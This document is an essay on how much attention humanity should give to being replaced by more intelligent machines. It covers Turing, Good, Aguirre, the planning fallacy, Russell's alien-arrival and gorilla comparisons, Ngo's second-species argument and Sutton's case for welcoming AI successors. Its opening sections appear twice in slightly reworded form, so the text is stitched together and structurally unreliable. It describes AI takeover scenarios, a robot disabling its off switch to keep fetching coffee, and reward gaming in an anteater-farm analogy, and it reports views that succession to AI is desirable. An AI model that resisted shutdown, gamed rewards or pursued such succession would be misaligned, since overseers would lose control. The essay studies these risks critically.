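# How much attention humanity should give to its replacement by more intelligent agents

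## The question and the terms needed to answer it

The replacement of humanity by more intelligent machines is a possible future discussed in artificial intelligence (AI) research, philosophy and public policy. In this future, machines outperform people at most intellectual work and come to make the decisions that people make now. Researchers disagree about whether this will happen, how soon, and whether it would be a disaster. Societies have to decide how much money, labour and political time to give the prospect before researchers agree, just as a town has to budget for a sea wall without knowing when the next flood will come.

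The idea that machines might take control is older than the electronic computer. It appears in Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, which the mathematician Alan Turing had in mind when he took up the subject in 1951. In *Can digital computers think?* (1951), a BBC radio talk given on 15 May, Turing reasoned that if a machine could think, it might think better than people do, and that even if people could still switch it off, the species would feel "greatly humbled". He compared the danger with the possibility that pigs or rats might overtake humanity. People don't worry about that possibility because they have lived beside these animals for so long without seeing their intelligence grow much. Turing thought the danger from machines was closer. He called it "remote but not astronomically remote" and said it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years if it came at all. He went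 further in *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory* (1951), a lecture to the '51 Society in Manchester. Once machines began to think, he said, they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and people should expect them to take control at some stage.

Turing's radio talk was one of five in a series by British computing pioneers. Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, found repeated assurances in the series, though not from Turing, that the work was not leading to the "electronic brains" of the newspapers. The only review of any of the talks that Jones could find was by the critic Martin Armstrong, who wrote that the idea of a thinking machine did not frighten him and thought it misused the word "think".

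Fourteen years later, the British statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction, and in 1970 he suggested that somebody start an association to deal with the dangers.

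Good's remark shows how rarely he met the argument, but it doesn't establish that the subject was neglected. A neglected subject gets less attention than it deserves, and neither Good nor Turing offered a standard for how much attention this one deserves.

### Replacement

Replacement means that machines more capable than humans take over the decisions and work that now give humans control of their future, whether or not humans survive. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre uses the term "replacement species" in this sense, and writes that such machines might treat people well or badly, but the future would belong to them either way. For example, replacement would have happened in a country whose citizens are healthy, rich and still hold elections, if machines draw up the budget, command the army and run every large firm, and no human understands these systems well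 enough to overrule them.

Job loss is different from replacement. A translator who loses her work to software loses her wage, but she still votes, and humans still own the agency that dismissed her and write the law that governs it. Job loss on a large enough scale could be a step towards replacement, since governments and employers listen to people partly because they need their labour, but a society can lose a great many jobs while humans remain firmly in charge.

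Extinction and replacement can each happen without the other. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave nobody in control, human or machine, while in the country with machine-run budgets, nobody has died. Existential risk is a broader term that covers extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Whether a replacement counts as an existential catastrophe therefore depends on what the machines do afterwards and on what one values.

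Voluntary handover differs from replacement in that humanity consents to it, though the end state might look the same. An example would be a worldwide vote, after decades of testing, to give machines certain powers permanently. Aguirre wants governments to stop the development of smarter-than-human general-purpose systems, but allows that humanity might one day choose to build "more sovereign" ones, after it has developed the science and institutions to do so safely. A harder case falls between the two. If thousands of firms and ministries each delegate a little more to machines, for sensible reasons, and nobody decides on the total, the result counts as replacement because no one chose it.

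Replacement does not strictly require superintelligence, a machine that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Machines could take over many decisions while the best humans still outperform them at some tasks. A superintelligence that people kept as an adviser would not replace anyone, though Aguirre thinks people could not keep it in that role for long.

### Attention

Attention here means the money, working time, research, political time and public notice that a society gives to an issue. Each has to be measured separately, by the amount spent, people employed, studies completed, hours of hearings and negotiation, and news coverage or survey answers.

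Public interest in a danger doesn't always lead people to work on it, as Britain showed around 1951. Newspapers had been writing about electronic brains since 1946. The BBC broadcast 24 programmes on computers and related subjects between 1946 and the end of 1956, and according to Jones, a single talk on the service that carried Turing's might reach about 90,000 people. At the Festival of Britain, visitors could play Nim, a simple counter game, against a computer. The public had noticed thinking machines, yet in 1970 Good was still asking for an association to deal with their dangers, which suggests that few people, if any, had made those dangers their job. Someone judging how seriously Britain took the matter would therefore have reached opposite conclusions from headlines and from staff numbers. Headlines are also an imperfect measure because most of that coverage was about whether machines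 could think rather than whether they would take over.

Money is the indicator of attention that needs the most careful interpretation. Aguirre put annual investment in AI at hundreds of billions of dollars in early 2025, but nearly all of that pays for capability research, which aims to make AI systems able to do more. This spending does not measure attention to replacement, and it may bring replacement nearer. Spending on safety research, which aims to make AI systems less likely to cause harm or escape human direction, is a much better indicator. The two kinds of research overlap, however, because a technique that makes a system follow instructions reliably also makes it easier to sell.

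### Likelihood, value and the effect of effort

How much attention replacement deserves depends on how likely it is, how good or bad it would be, and how much extra effort would change. People often treat these as one question, and Good and Aguirre show why they need separating. Both think machines far beyond human ability are possible, and both want people to take the prospect more seriously. But Good claims at the start of his paper that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, while Aguirre wants governments to cap the computing power that goes into AI so that nobody builds one. A reader whom both had convinced that the subject is important would still not know whether to speed the work up or stop it.

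A little arithmetic shows where effort comes in. Let *L* be the loss if replacement happens and goes badly, and suppose that spending an extra sum *c* lowers the probability of that outcome by Δ*p*. The spending is worth it when

Δ*p* × *L* > *c*.

The probability itself, *p*, does not appear, but it limits how much risk any programme can remove. The relevant quantity is the marginal return, the risk removed by the next unit of money or labour. Suppose one danger has a 20 per cent chance of striking and no possible remedy, while an equally harmful danger has a 1 per cent chance that a modest programme would halve. Money spent on preventing the first would not reduce the risk at all, while the programme for the second would reduce it by half a percentage point.

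So knowing that replacement is very likely, or very unlikely, does not settle how much attention it deserves. Someone who thinks it inevitable can recommend doing nothing because effort would fail, and someone who thinks it impossible can recommend the same because there is nothing to prevent. But often nobody knows Δ*p* until somebody has done some research, and that is a reason to give replacement some attention even when no remedy is in sight.

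### Inside view, outside view and reference class

Estimates of likelihood come from two kinds of reasoning, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky distinguished in their work on planning. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman traces the distinction to the 1970s, when he led a team writing a textbook for a high-school course on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had fared. Fox said that about 40 per cent had never finished, and that the others he could recall had taken seven to ten years. He rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. Fox had known all this when he wrote down his own optimistic estimate.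 The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

The two-year guess came from an inside view, which judges a case by its own details and causes. Here, those were the chapters already written and the pace so far. An outside view sets those details aside and judges the case by how a set of similar cases, called the reference class, turned out. Kahneman calls the close match between Fox's range and the actual eight years a fluke. He claims only that a well-chosen reference class will show roughly where the answer lies.

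Kahneman and Tversky (1977) explain in *Intuitive Prediction* why plans run late. A building opens on time only if no strike, late delivery, freak weather or other mishap delays it. Each mishap is unlikely, but with ten independent mishaps at 10 per cent each, the chance of at least one is about 65 per cent. Planners picture the plan and give too little weight to this combined chance, so they underestimate the time needed. Kahneman and Tversky called this the planning fallacy.

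Their remedy keeps some of the inside view. The forecaster starts from the average of the reference class and moves towards the intuitive estimate only as far as such estimates have predictive value:

forecast = class average + *r* × (intuitive estimate − class average),

where *r* runs from 0, when hunches bear no relation to results, to 1, when they are perfect. If novels of a certain type sell 10,000 copies on average, an editor's enthusiasm points to 50,000, and *r* is 0.3, the forecast is 22,000.

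Seventeen years later, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) tested the account in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*. They asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their theses. The average best estimate was 33.9 days and the average actual time was 55.5, excluding four students who had still not finished two semesters later. Fewer than a third met their best estimate, and fewer than half met the date they gave for the case where everything went as badly as it could. Students who predicted longer times tended to take longer (the correlation was 0.77), so the inside view put the students in roughly the right order but underestimated their times. In a further experiment, the bias disappeared when the researchers had people connect their past experience to the prediction. Observers who predicted other people's completion times overestimated them. I would therefore not read the planning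 fallacy as a general rule that everything arrives later than forecast.

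## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI), philosophers and policymakers discuss the possibility that more intelligent machines will replace humanity. In this future, machines would outperform people at most intellectual work and come to make the decisions that people make now. Researchers disagree about whether this will happen, how soon, and whether it would be a disaster. Societies cannot wait for them to agree before deciding how much money, labour and political time to give the prospect.

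Samuel Butler imagined machines taking control in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, and the mathematician Alan Turing cited Butler when he took up the subject in 1951. In a BBC radio talk on 15 May of that year, *Can digital computers think?* (1951), Turing reasoned that if a machine could think, it might think better than people do, and that even if people could still switch it off, the species would feel "greatly humbled". He compared this danger with the possibility that pigs or rats might overtake humanity, which people don't worry about because they have lived beside these animals for so long without seeing their intelligence grow much. Turing thought the danger from machines was closer. He called it "remote but not astronomically remote" and thought that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. In *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory* (1951), a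 lecture to the '51 Society in Manchester, he said that once machines began to think, they would probably soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

Turing's radio talk was one of five in a series by British computing pioneers. Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, found that the speakers other than Turing repeatedly assured listeners that the work was not leading to the "electronic brains" of the newspapers. Jones could find only one review of any of the talks, by the critic Martin Armstrong, and it was of Turing's. Armstrong wrote that the idea of a thinking machine did not frighten him; he thought it misused the word "think".

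Fourteen years later, the British statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The paper defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, a process Good called an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction, and in 1970 he suggested that somebody start an association to deal with the dangers.

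Good's remark is evidence that he rarely met the argument, but it doesn't establish that the subject was neglected. A subject is neglected when it gets less attention than it deserves, and neither Good nor Turing offered a standard for how much attention this one deserves.

### Replacement

Replacement means that machines more capable than humans take over the decisions and work that now give humans control of their future, whether or not humans survive. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) describes something close to this, a "replacement species" that might treat people well or badly but to which the future would belong either way. Replacement would have happened, for example, in a country whose citizens were healthy, rich and still held elections, if machines drew up the budget, commanded the army and ran every large firm, and no human understood these systems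 well enough to overrule them.

Job loss is different from replacement. A translator who loses her job to software loses her wage, but she still votes, and humans still own the agency that dismissed her and write the law that governs it. Job loss on a large enough scale could become a step towards replacement, since governments and employers listen to people partly because they need their labour. But a society can lose a great many jobs while humans remain firmly in charge.

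Extinction can also happen without replacement, as it would if an asteroid killed everyone and left neither humans nor machines in control. In the country with machine-run budgets, by contrast, nobody has died. Existential risk is the broader term, covering extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Whether a replacement counts as an existential catastrophe therefore depends on what the machines do afterwards and on what one values.

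Voluntary handover differs from replacement in that humanity consents to it, though the end state might look the same. Aguirre wants governments to prevent the development of smarter-than-human, autonomous, general-purpose systems, but he allows that humanity might one day choose to build "more sovereign" ones, after it has developed the science and the institutions to do so safely. An example would be a worldwide vote, after decades of testing, to give machines certain powers permanently. A harder case falls between the two, when thousands of firms and ministries each delegate a little more to machines for sensible reasons, but nobody ever decides on the total. That case belongs under replacement, because no one chose the result.

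None of this strictly requires superintelligence, a machine that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Machines could take over many decisions while the best humans still outperform them at some tasks. And a superintelligence that people managed to keep as an adviser would not have replaced anyone, though Aguirre thinks nobody could control such a machine.

### Attention

Attention is the money, working time, research, political time and public notice that a society gives to an issue. Each needs its own measure: money spent, people employed, studies completed, hours of hearings and negotiation, and news coverage or survey answers.

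The public can notice thinking machines without anyone being employed to work on their dangers, as seems to have happened in Britain around 1951. Newspapers had been writing about electronic brains since 1946. The BBC broadcast 24 programmes on computers and related subjects between 1946 and the end of 1956, and by Jones's account a single talk on the service that carried Turing's might reach about 90,000 people. At the Festival of Britain, visitors could play Nim, a simple counter game, against a computer. Yet in 1970 Good was still asking for an association to deal with the dangers of thinking machines, which suggests that few people, if any, had made those dangers their job. Headline counts and staff counts would therefore have led to opposite conclusions about how seriously Britain took the matter. Headline counts could also overstate attention to the dangers, because much of the coverage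 was about whether machines could think rather than whether they would take over.

Spending needs the most careful interpretation of any measure of attention. In early 2025, Aguirre put annual investment in advancing AI at hundreds of billions of dollars. That money pays for capability research, which is meant to make AI systems able to do more. Such spending is not in itself attention to replacement, and it may bring replacement nearer. A much better indicator of attention is spending on safety research, which is meant to make AI systems less likely to cause harm or escape human direction. The two kinds of research overlap, since a technique that makes a system follow instructions reliably also makes it easier to sell.

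### Likelihood, value and the effect of effort

How much attention replacement deserves depends on three things that people often confuse: how likely it is, how good or bad it would be, and how much difference extra effort would make. Good and Aguirre show why these need to be separated. Both think machines could far exceed human ability, and both think the prospect matters enormously. But Good opens his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, while Aguirre wants governments to cap the computing power that goes into AI so that nobody builds one. Agreeing with both that the subject is important therefore doesn't settle whether to speed the work up or stop it.

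A little arithmetic shows where effort comes in. Let *L* be the loss if replacement happens and goes badly, and suppose that spending an extra sum *c* lowers the probability of that outcome by Δ*p*. The spending is worth it when

Δ*p* × *L* > *c*.

The probability itself, *p*, does not appear, but it sets a ceiling, because no programme can remove more risk than there is. Suppose one danger has a 20 per cent chance of striking and no possible remedy, while an equally harmful one has a 1 per cent chance, which a modest programme would halve. Spending on prevention would do nothing about the first danger but would cut the chance of the second by half a percentage point. Economists would call the risk removed by the next unit of money or labour the marginal return.

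A very low or very high probability of replacement therefore does not settle how much attention it should get. People who think replacement is inevitable can recommend doing nothing because effort would fail, and people who think it is impossible can recommend the same because there is nothing to prevent. But often nobody knows Δ*p* until somebody has done some research, which is a reason to give replacement some attention even when no remedy is known.

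### Inside view, outside view and reference class

In their work on planning, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky distinguished two kinds of reasoning that can produce estimates of likelihood. Kahneman's *Beware the ‘inside view’* traces the distinction to the 1970s, when he led a team writing a high-school textbook on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. The answers ranged from a year and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how similar teams had fared. Fox said that about 40 per cent had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. Fox had known all this when he wrote down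 his own optimistic estimate. The team carried on and finished the book eight years later.

The two-year guess came from taking an inside view, which means judging a case by its own details and causes, here the chapters already written and the pace so far. Taking an outside view means setting those details aside and judging the case by how similar cases, called the reference class, turned out. Kahneman calls the close match between Fox's range and the actual eight years a fluke. He claims only that a well-chosen reference class will show roughly where the answer lies.

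Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, point out that a building opens on time only if there is no strike, late delivery, freak weather or other mishap. Each mishap is improbable, but with ten independent mishaps at 10 per cent each, the chance of at least one is about 65 per cent. Planners concentrate on the plan and underestimate that combined chance, so they underestimate how long the work will take. Kahneman and Tversky named this error the planning fallacy.

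Their remedy keeps some of the inside view. The forecaster starts from the average of the reference class and moves towards the intuitive estimate only as far as such estimates have predictive value:

forecast = class average + *r* × (intuitive estimate − class average),

where *r* runs from 0, when hunches bear no relation to results, to 1, when they are perfect. If novels of a certain type sell 10,000 copies on average, an editor's enthusiasm points to 50,000, and *r* is 0.3, the forecast is 22,000.

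Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) tested the account in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* by asking 37 psychology students when they would hand in their theses. The average best estimate was 33.9 days, and the average actual time was 55.5 days, excluding four students who had still not finished two semesters later. Fewer than a third met their best estimate, and fewer than half met the date they gave on the assumption that everything went as badly as it could. Still, the students who predicted longer times did take longer (the correlation was 0.77), so predictions from the inside view put the students in roughly the right order but were too short. In a later experiment, the bias disappeared when the researchers had people connect their past experience to the prediction. Observers overestimated how long other people would take, so the planning fallacy does not mean that everything takes longer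 than forecast.

Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, attribute bold forecasts to a strong tendency to regard each problem as unique. In *Delusions of Success*, a reply to a later article of theirs, Bent Flyvbjerg (2003), who studies large projects, argued that they underrated another cause, which is that people deliberately distort forecasts to get ventures started. His objection also applies to AI, where some of the boldest forecasts come from companies that are raising money.

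Choosing the reference class is the hard part. For a new novel, Kahneman and Tversky consider other books by the same author, books on the same topic, and hard-cover novels in general. The broad class provides plenty of data, but its books may have little in common with the new one. Narrowing the class makes the books more similar but leaves fewer of them. According to the online forum LessWrong, people have since used "outside view" more broadly, but the term in its original sense requires an actual set of past cases.

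Replacement seems to have no comparable past cases, since no machines have yet displaced the species that built them. Kahneman and Tversky accept that for some essentially unique problems, such as predicting the date of a cure for leukaemia, a forecaster has only the details of the case to go on. They also suggest changing the quantity being predicted. For example, products based on different technologies are hard to compare by cost but much easier to compare by the percentage by which they exceeded their budgets. The same approach helps here, because there are records of how earlier warnings about technology turned out and of what societies spend on other dangers.

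### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

The details of the case have changed quickly. In March 2025 Aguirre wrote that general-purpose AI systems already matched typical humans on a wide variety of tasks, and that AI was contributing more and more to its own improvement. He said the systems still lagged in autonomy, which the major companies had turned their resources to improving, and that a critical threshold would come when they matched human researchers at AI research. He reported that expert estimates of the time left before machines matched and then exceeded people had fallen over ten years from decades or centuries to less than ten years. He also cited forecasters with good track records who gave a 25 per cent chance that artificial general intelligence, by some definition, would arrive within one to two years, a window that includes late 2026. Definitions vary, and Aguirre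 was arguing for limits on such systems, so his dates need checking against other evidence.

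## The alien-arrival comparison and the second most intelligent species

Humanity has no past replacement to learn from, so several writers have reasoned from an imagined case in which the right response seems obvious. The best-known example is in The Independent's *Stephen Hawking*, a 2014 article by the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They imagined a superior alien civilisation sending a message that it would arrive in a few decades. People would probably not reply "OK, call us when you get here – we'll leave the lights on", but the four scientists thought the world was treating AI more or less this way. They named only four non-profit institutes as exceptions to the lack of serious research.

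Russell recalls in *Human Compatible* (2019) that he first tried the comparison in November 2013, on an audience of mostly retired people at a south London art gallery. In that version the aliens gave thirty to fifty years' notice. For a later talk he rewrote the story as an exchange of emails, in which the aliens' warning gets an automatic reply saying that humanity is out of the office and will respond when it returns.

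The story contains an argument with three premises:

1. A credible notice that superior agents will arrive within decades would warrant a large response.
2. Advanced AI resembles such a notice in the respects that make a large response right.
3. The actual response to advanced AI is small.

If all three hold, the response to AI should be larger than it is, though they don't determine how much larger. To be consistent, anyone who would mobilise for the aliens but not for AI has to name a relevant difference between them.

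### Would the aliens warrant a large response?

Russell told his audience that "pandemonium" would not begin to describe the reaction to the aliens' notice. He was predicting how people would behave, and people sometimes panic about things that don't deserve it. A large response is warranted only if preparation could change the outcome, and it isn't obvious what humanity could do against a civilisation that can cross interstellar space. Still, governments could try to find out what the visitors wanted and agree on who should answer them. This would be worth doing even if the aliens were friendly, because they could bring enormous benefits that a clumsy welcome might lose.

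People who agree that superior aliens would be dangerous can still disagree about what to do. Hawking warned in 2010 that a more advanced civilisation would probably destroy humanity. Livio (2015), in *Intelligent Machines*, notes that this warning and Hawking's similar one about AI could together imply that people should neither look for aliens nor try to build superior machines. The economist Wim Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, instead recommends speeding up AI development as a precaution. He reasons that if intelligent life on Earth is on course to produce superintelligent machines, life elsewhere has probably done so already. Any advanced aliens that humanity meets are therefore likely to be AIs, and people may need AI to detect them and defend themselves.

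Naudé bases one of his two reasons for expecting hostility on a simple game. Earth chooses whether to broadcast its existence, and a civilisation that hears the broadcast can reply, keep quiet or strike. He assumes that peaceful contact is worth nothing to either side, while a strike destroys Earth and rids the attacker of a possible future threat with no downside. The aliens' best move is then to strike, so Earth's is to stay silent. But this result depends on the assumed payoffs. If trade or knowledge had some value, or if striking risked revealing the attacker's position (a danger Naudé mentions), the aliens might do better to reply.

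The timing is a bigger problem for Naudé's advice. He cites an estimate that humanity will meet an expanding alien civilisation in around 500 million years. Fifty years spent making AI safer would be one ten-millionth of that time. Hidden civilisations might be closer, but the argument is a much better reason to have advanced AI eventually than to hurry. Naudé presents it as a thought experiment and accepts that human biases may distort it.

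### Does advanced AI resemble the notice?

In Russell's story, the aliens have sent a message, so people know that they exist, are more advanced and are coming. The equivalent claims about superintelligence are forecasts. Russell says that superintelligent AI is much more likely to arrive than a superior alien civilisation, but he is comparing it with alien visits in general. Its arrival is much less certain than that of the aliens in his story.

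Suppose instead that astronomers gave the message a 10 per cent chance of being genuine. A defence programme that would cut the risk of disaster by 20 percentage points if aliens were certainly coming would now cut it by 2 points. The most it would be worth paying for the programme would also fall to a tenth, which would still be a huge sum. At one chance in a million, most people would reasonably worry about other things first. The verdict therefore depends heavily on the probability, which the alien story does not establish. Doubt also makes it worth checking whether the message is genuine before building anything expensive. For AI, this means measuring what current systems can do and how fast they are improving.

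The aliens also give a range of dates for their arrival, while AI's arrival has no announced date. Russell's own estimate for AI was longer than the one in his story. *Russell's Human Compatible*, a review by the economist Robin Hanson on Overcoming Bias, quotes Russell as giving a timeline of about eighty years, which Russell called considerably more conservative than the typical AI researcher's. He added that superintelligence could arrive quite suddenly if only one conceptual breakthrough were missing. An uncertain date weakens the case for mobilising everyone at once but strengthens the case for starting early on work that takes a long time, because nobody will announce when it is about to be too late to start.

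The biggest difference between AI and arriving aliens is that people build AI. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave this as his example of what the alien comparison leaves out, and in January 2024 he called the comparison "very far from a knock-down case". An AI built in laboratories on Earth and taught from human books might well be less dangerous than an alien stranger. Its designers could try to give it human concerns, and customers would avoid systems that caused harm. Russell made the same commercial point in 2016 in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*. He thought a domestic robot that cooked the family cat for dinner would put its whole industry out of business.

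Yet if humans designed the aliens, they could deserve more attention, because effort would achieve more. Engineers can test a machine, change it or decide not to build it, which they can't do with an invader. Russell thinks that having some say over AI is perhaps the most important difference between it and aliens. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, the probability of disaster, *p*, may be lower while the reduction that effort can achieve, Δ*p*, is higher. An agreement to hold back might be harder to reach, though, because some of the people who would have to agree would be making money from the aliens.

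Control over the design may also help less than expected. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, a chapter for a 2026 volume on AI ethics, Conitzer imagines that ants had been able to make humans serve their interests. In one version, the humans loyally build bridges and spear anteaters but never study disease, and the colonies die of an infection. In another, humans who are rewarded for killing anteaters set up anteater farms so that they can release the animals beside the colonies and kill them. In a third, humans may take only actions that ants can recognise, so they can lead infected ants away from the nest but can't develop an antifungal. The ants have no concepts for most of what humans can do, so they can't ask for the best options or rule out the worst. Conitzer assumes the ants fully succeed in building whatever kind of obedience they choose, and still finds no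 version entirely satisfactory. His argument is strongest when the gap in intelligence is as wide as the one between ants and people. Designers of machines only a little more capable than themselves would understand much more of what they were asking for.

AI also comes in stages, as if the aliens arrived one at a time, beginning with some less capable than people. Earth could then learn from each arrival and would need less preparation before the first. But no single landing would seem like an emergency, and people might give the newcomers one job after another until stopping the landings was no longer practical. People would therefore need to monitor the arrivals steadily and agree in advance on what would justify a halt. This version also assumes that the arrivals stay gradual, but machines can be copied, and if Good was right that they could design better machines, the later aliens might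 come all at once.

### Is the response small?

The claim that the world was ignoring AI has become outdated faster than the rest of the comparison. Russell revised it in 2023, after he and more than 30,000 others had signed an open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. "At the end of March", he said in TIME's *Stuart Russell*, "humanity returned to the office." He also thought it had become much more likely that general-purpose AI would arrive before anyone had worked out how to make it safe. Both the response and the need for it had grown, and only current figures for funding and staff can show whether the gap between them has narrowed.

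Whether a response counts as small also depends on how large one thinks it should be. Dihal (2020), in *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, a review of *Human Compatible*, complained that too many people were writing about superintelligence instead of more pressing problems such as algorithmic injustice. She accepted that a few brilliant people should study it, with the emphasis on "a few". Russell asked for little more. He closed his chapter on the AI debate by quoting the blogger Scott Alexander, who suggested getting "a couple of bright people" to start on preliminary aspects of the problem. This is a modest request compared with the pandemonium in the alien-arrival story. The two are easier to reconcile if superintelligence is eighty years away, since a small group could then find out what a larger effort should do. The request would be harder to defend if much less time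 were left.

### Gorillas and the second species

Russell also compares humanity's position to that of gorillas. He wrote in Scientific American that if gorillas had accidentally created humans, the now endangered primates would probably be wishing they hadn't. In *Human Compatible*, he uses the term "gorilla problem" for the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside much more intelligent machines. The comparison reverses Turing's remark about pigs and rats, since humanity has already overtaken gorillas.

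The comparison shows that a species can lose control of its future without anyone wishing it harm. Gorillas are endangered although few people hate them. Russell argues that the danger from machines comes from objectives that differ from what people really want. A robot whose only purpose is to fetch coffee would have reason to disable its off switch, because it can't fetch coffee while it's switched off.

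An article in the Taipei Times (2024) describes how the ancestors of gorillas gave rise to the human lineage by pure chance about 10 million years ago, whereas humans would not be creating their superiors by accident. Because people can see what they are building, attention might help them in a way it could not have helped gorillas, which never had a decision to make.

In *AGI safety from first principles*, Richard Ngo (2020) turned the comparison into what he calls the "second species" argument. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine able to do a wide range of intellectual tasks.) Humans control the world more than any other species does because intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. If AIs become better at this and don't want to obey, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Ngo thought this version relied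 on vague concepts, so he defended a more careful one. Without a concerted effort to prevent it, he argued, there is a significant chance that:

- people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans;
- those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals;
- their goals will conflict with what people want;
- they will gain control of humanity's future.

Ngo expects AIs to have large-scale goals because many training environments reward pursuing goals, and some of those goals will apply more widely than the training did. Ngo also expects conflict, because human desires are complex and existing tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate.

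Every step has to hold, so the probabilities multiply. A reader who gave each step 70 per cent, assuming the earlier ones, would get a 24 per cent chance of losing control. This is much lower than any single estimate, but more than twice the 10 per cent that seemed enough to justify a serious response to the aliens. The figures are only illustrative. Ngo's claim is about what happens without a concerted effort, so a reader who accepts it should expect effort to make some difference.

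The weakest point of the second species argument is the link between intelligence and power. In AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart list several objections to this link, including that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but have not come to dominate them in any obvious sense. Elephants and moths seldom want the same things, so this is a weak test, but it shows how little evidence there is for a general law that intelligence brings power. The argument rests mostly on the single case of humans, whose dominance might have come from something other than intelligence.

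A calculator, another of their examples, is better than any human at sums and has no power. Ngo's wording avoids this objection because he refers to ability at "the types of tasks by which we maintain and exert that control". This narrower claim needs different evidence, because solving hard mathematics problems does not show that a system could win an election, run an army or persuade a bank to lend it money.

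Grace and her colleagues also suggest that humans may dominate because they store and share knowledge through culture, rather than because individuals are so clever. A very intelligent person alone in a forest has little power. If this is right, a single brilliant machine would not automatically take charge, particularly while people owned the buildings, bank accounts and weapons. But AI systems can learn from the human written record, and people can run many copies of the same system. Ngo expects copying and cultural learning among AIs to matter on the way to superintelligence. The objection therefore makes sudden conquest by one machine less plausible than gradual replacement, in which large numbers of machines take over work inside human institutions.

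Carlsmith uses the species comparison when he has only two sentences to explain the risk, though he admits it is "very far from airtight logic". He also regrets that it presents new minds mainly as competitors, when meeting another intelligent species could inspire wonder as well as fear. Some people go further and think being overtaken could be good.

### Would a successor be welcome?

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who pioneered reinforcement learning, a method of training AI by trial and error, argues that people should think positively about succession to AI. He set out his reasons in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In the transcript, which Patel published as *Richard Sutton*, Sutton calls succession to AI or to augmented humans inevitable, for four reasons:

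- no government or consensus controls how the world is run;
- researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions;
- they will go on from human-level intelligence to superintelligence;
- over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

The last reason again relies on the link between intelligence and power, so the same objections apply. The absence of a world government is also not enough to support Sutton's argument, because countries don't have to agree on how to run the world to limit one technology.

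Sutton's optimism comes from a separate argument. He says that living things reproduce without understanding how they work, while designed minds could understand and deliberately change themselves. He considers the move to designed minds one of the universe's great transitions, after the formation of stars, planets and life. Sutton thinks people can choose whether to see AIs as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to be horrified by. He is open to change partly because he thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad".

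Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, reportedly holds a similar view. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* relays an essay which says that Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* describes Page arguing that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution and that restraining it would be wrong. Page also reportedly called Elon Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital minds. Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*, citing Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, says the two quarrelled over AI at Musk's birthday party in 2013, while a report quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* says Page made the remark at Musk's party in 2015. All of these are second-hand accounts of private conversations, so they are weak evidence of exactly what Page believes.

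Replacement would deserve much less attention if intelligence guaranteed good values, because any more intelligent successor would then be good and there would be little to prevent. Competition doesn't guarantee good values either, since it favors the minds that are best at winning resources. Patel told Sutton that although Nazis were human, people would still be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis. Calling AIs humanity's children therefore doesn't settle whether to hand over power to them. Patel thought people should give AIs sound values, as parents try to do for children whose lives they can't plan.

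Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to halt the development of superintelligence for the foreseeable future, also care about non-human minds. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a hastily built superintelligence might not be conscious and probably wouldn't want to fill the universe with flourishing minds. Soares describes one that kills everyone, including alien children, and then fills galaxies with elaborate puppet shows that nobody is there to watch. They think humanity should build superintelligence one day, after learning far more about how to do it. Many people dispute their forecast that rushing would probably kill everyone. A reader who rejects it can still accept that someone who hopes for worthy successors has a strong reason to care which minds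 people build.

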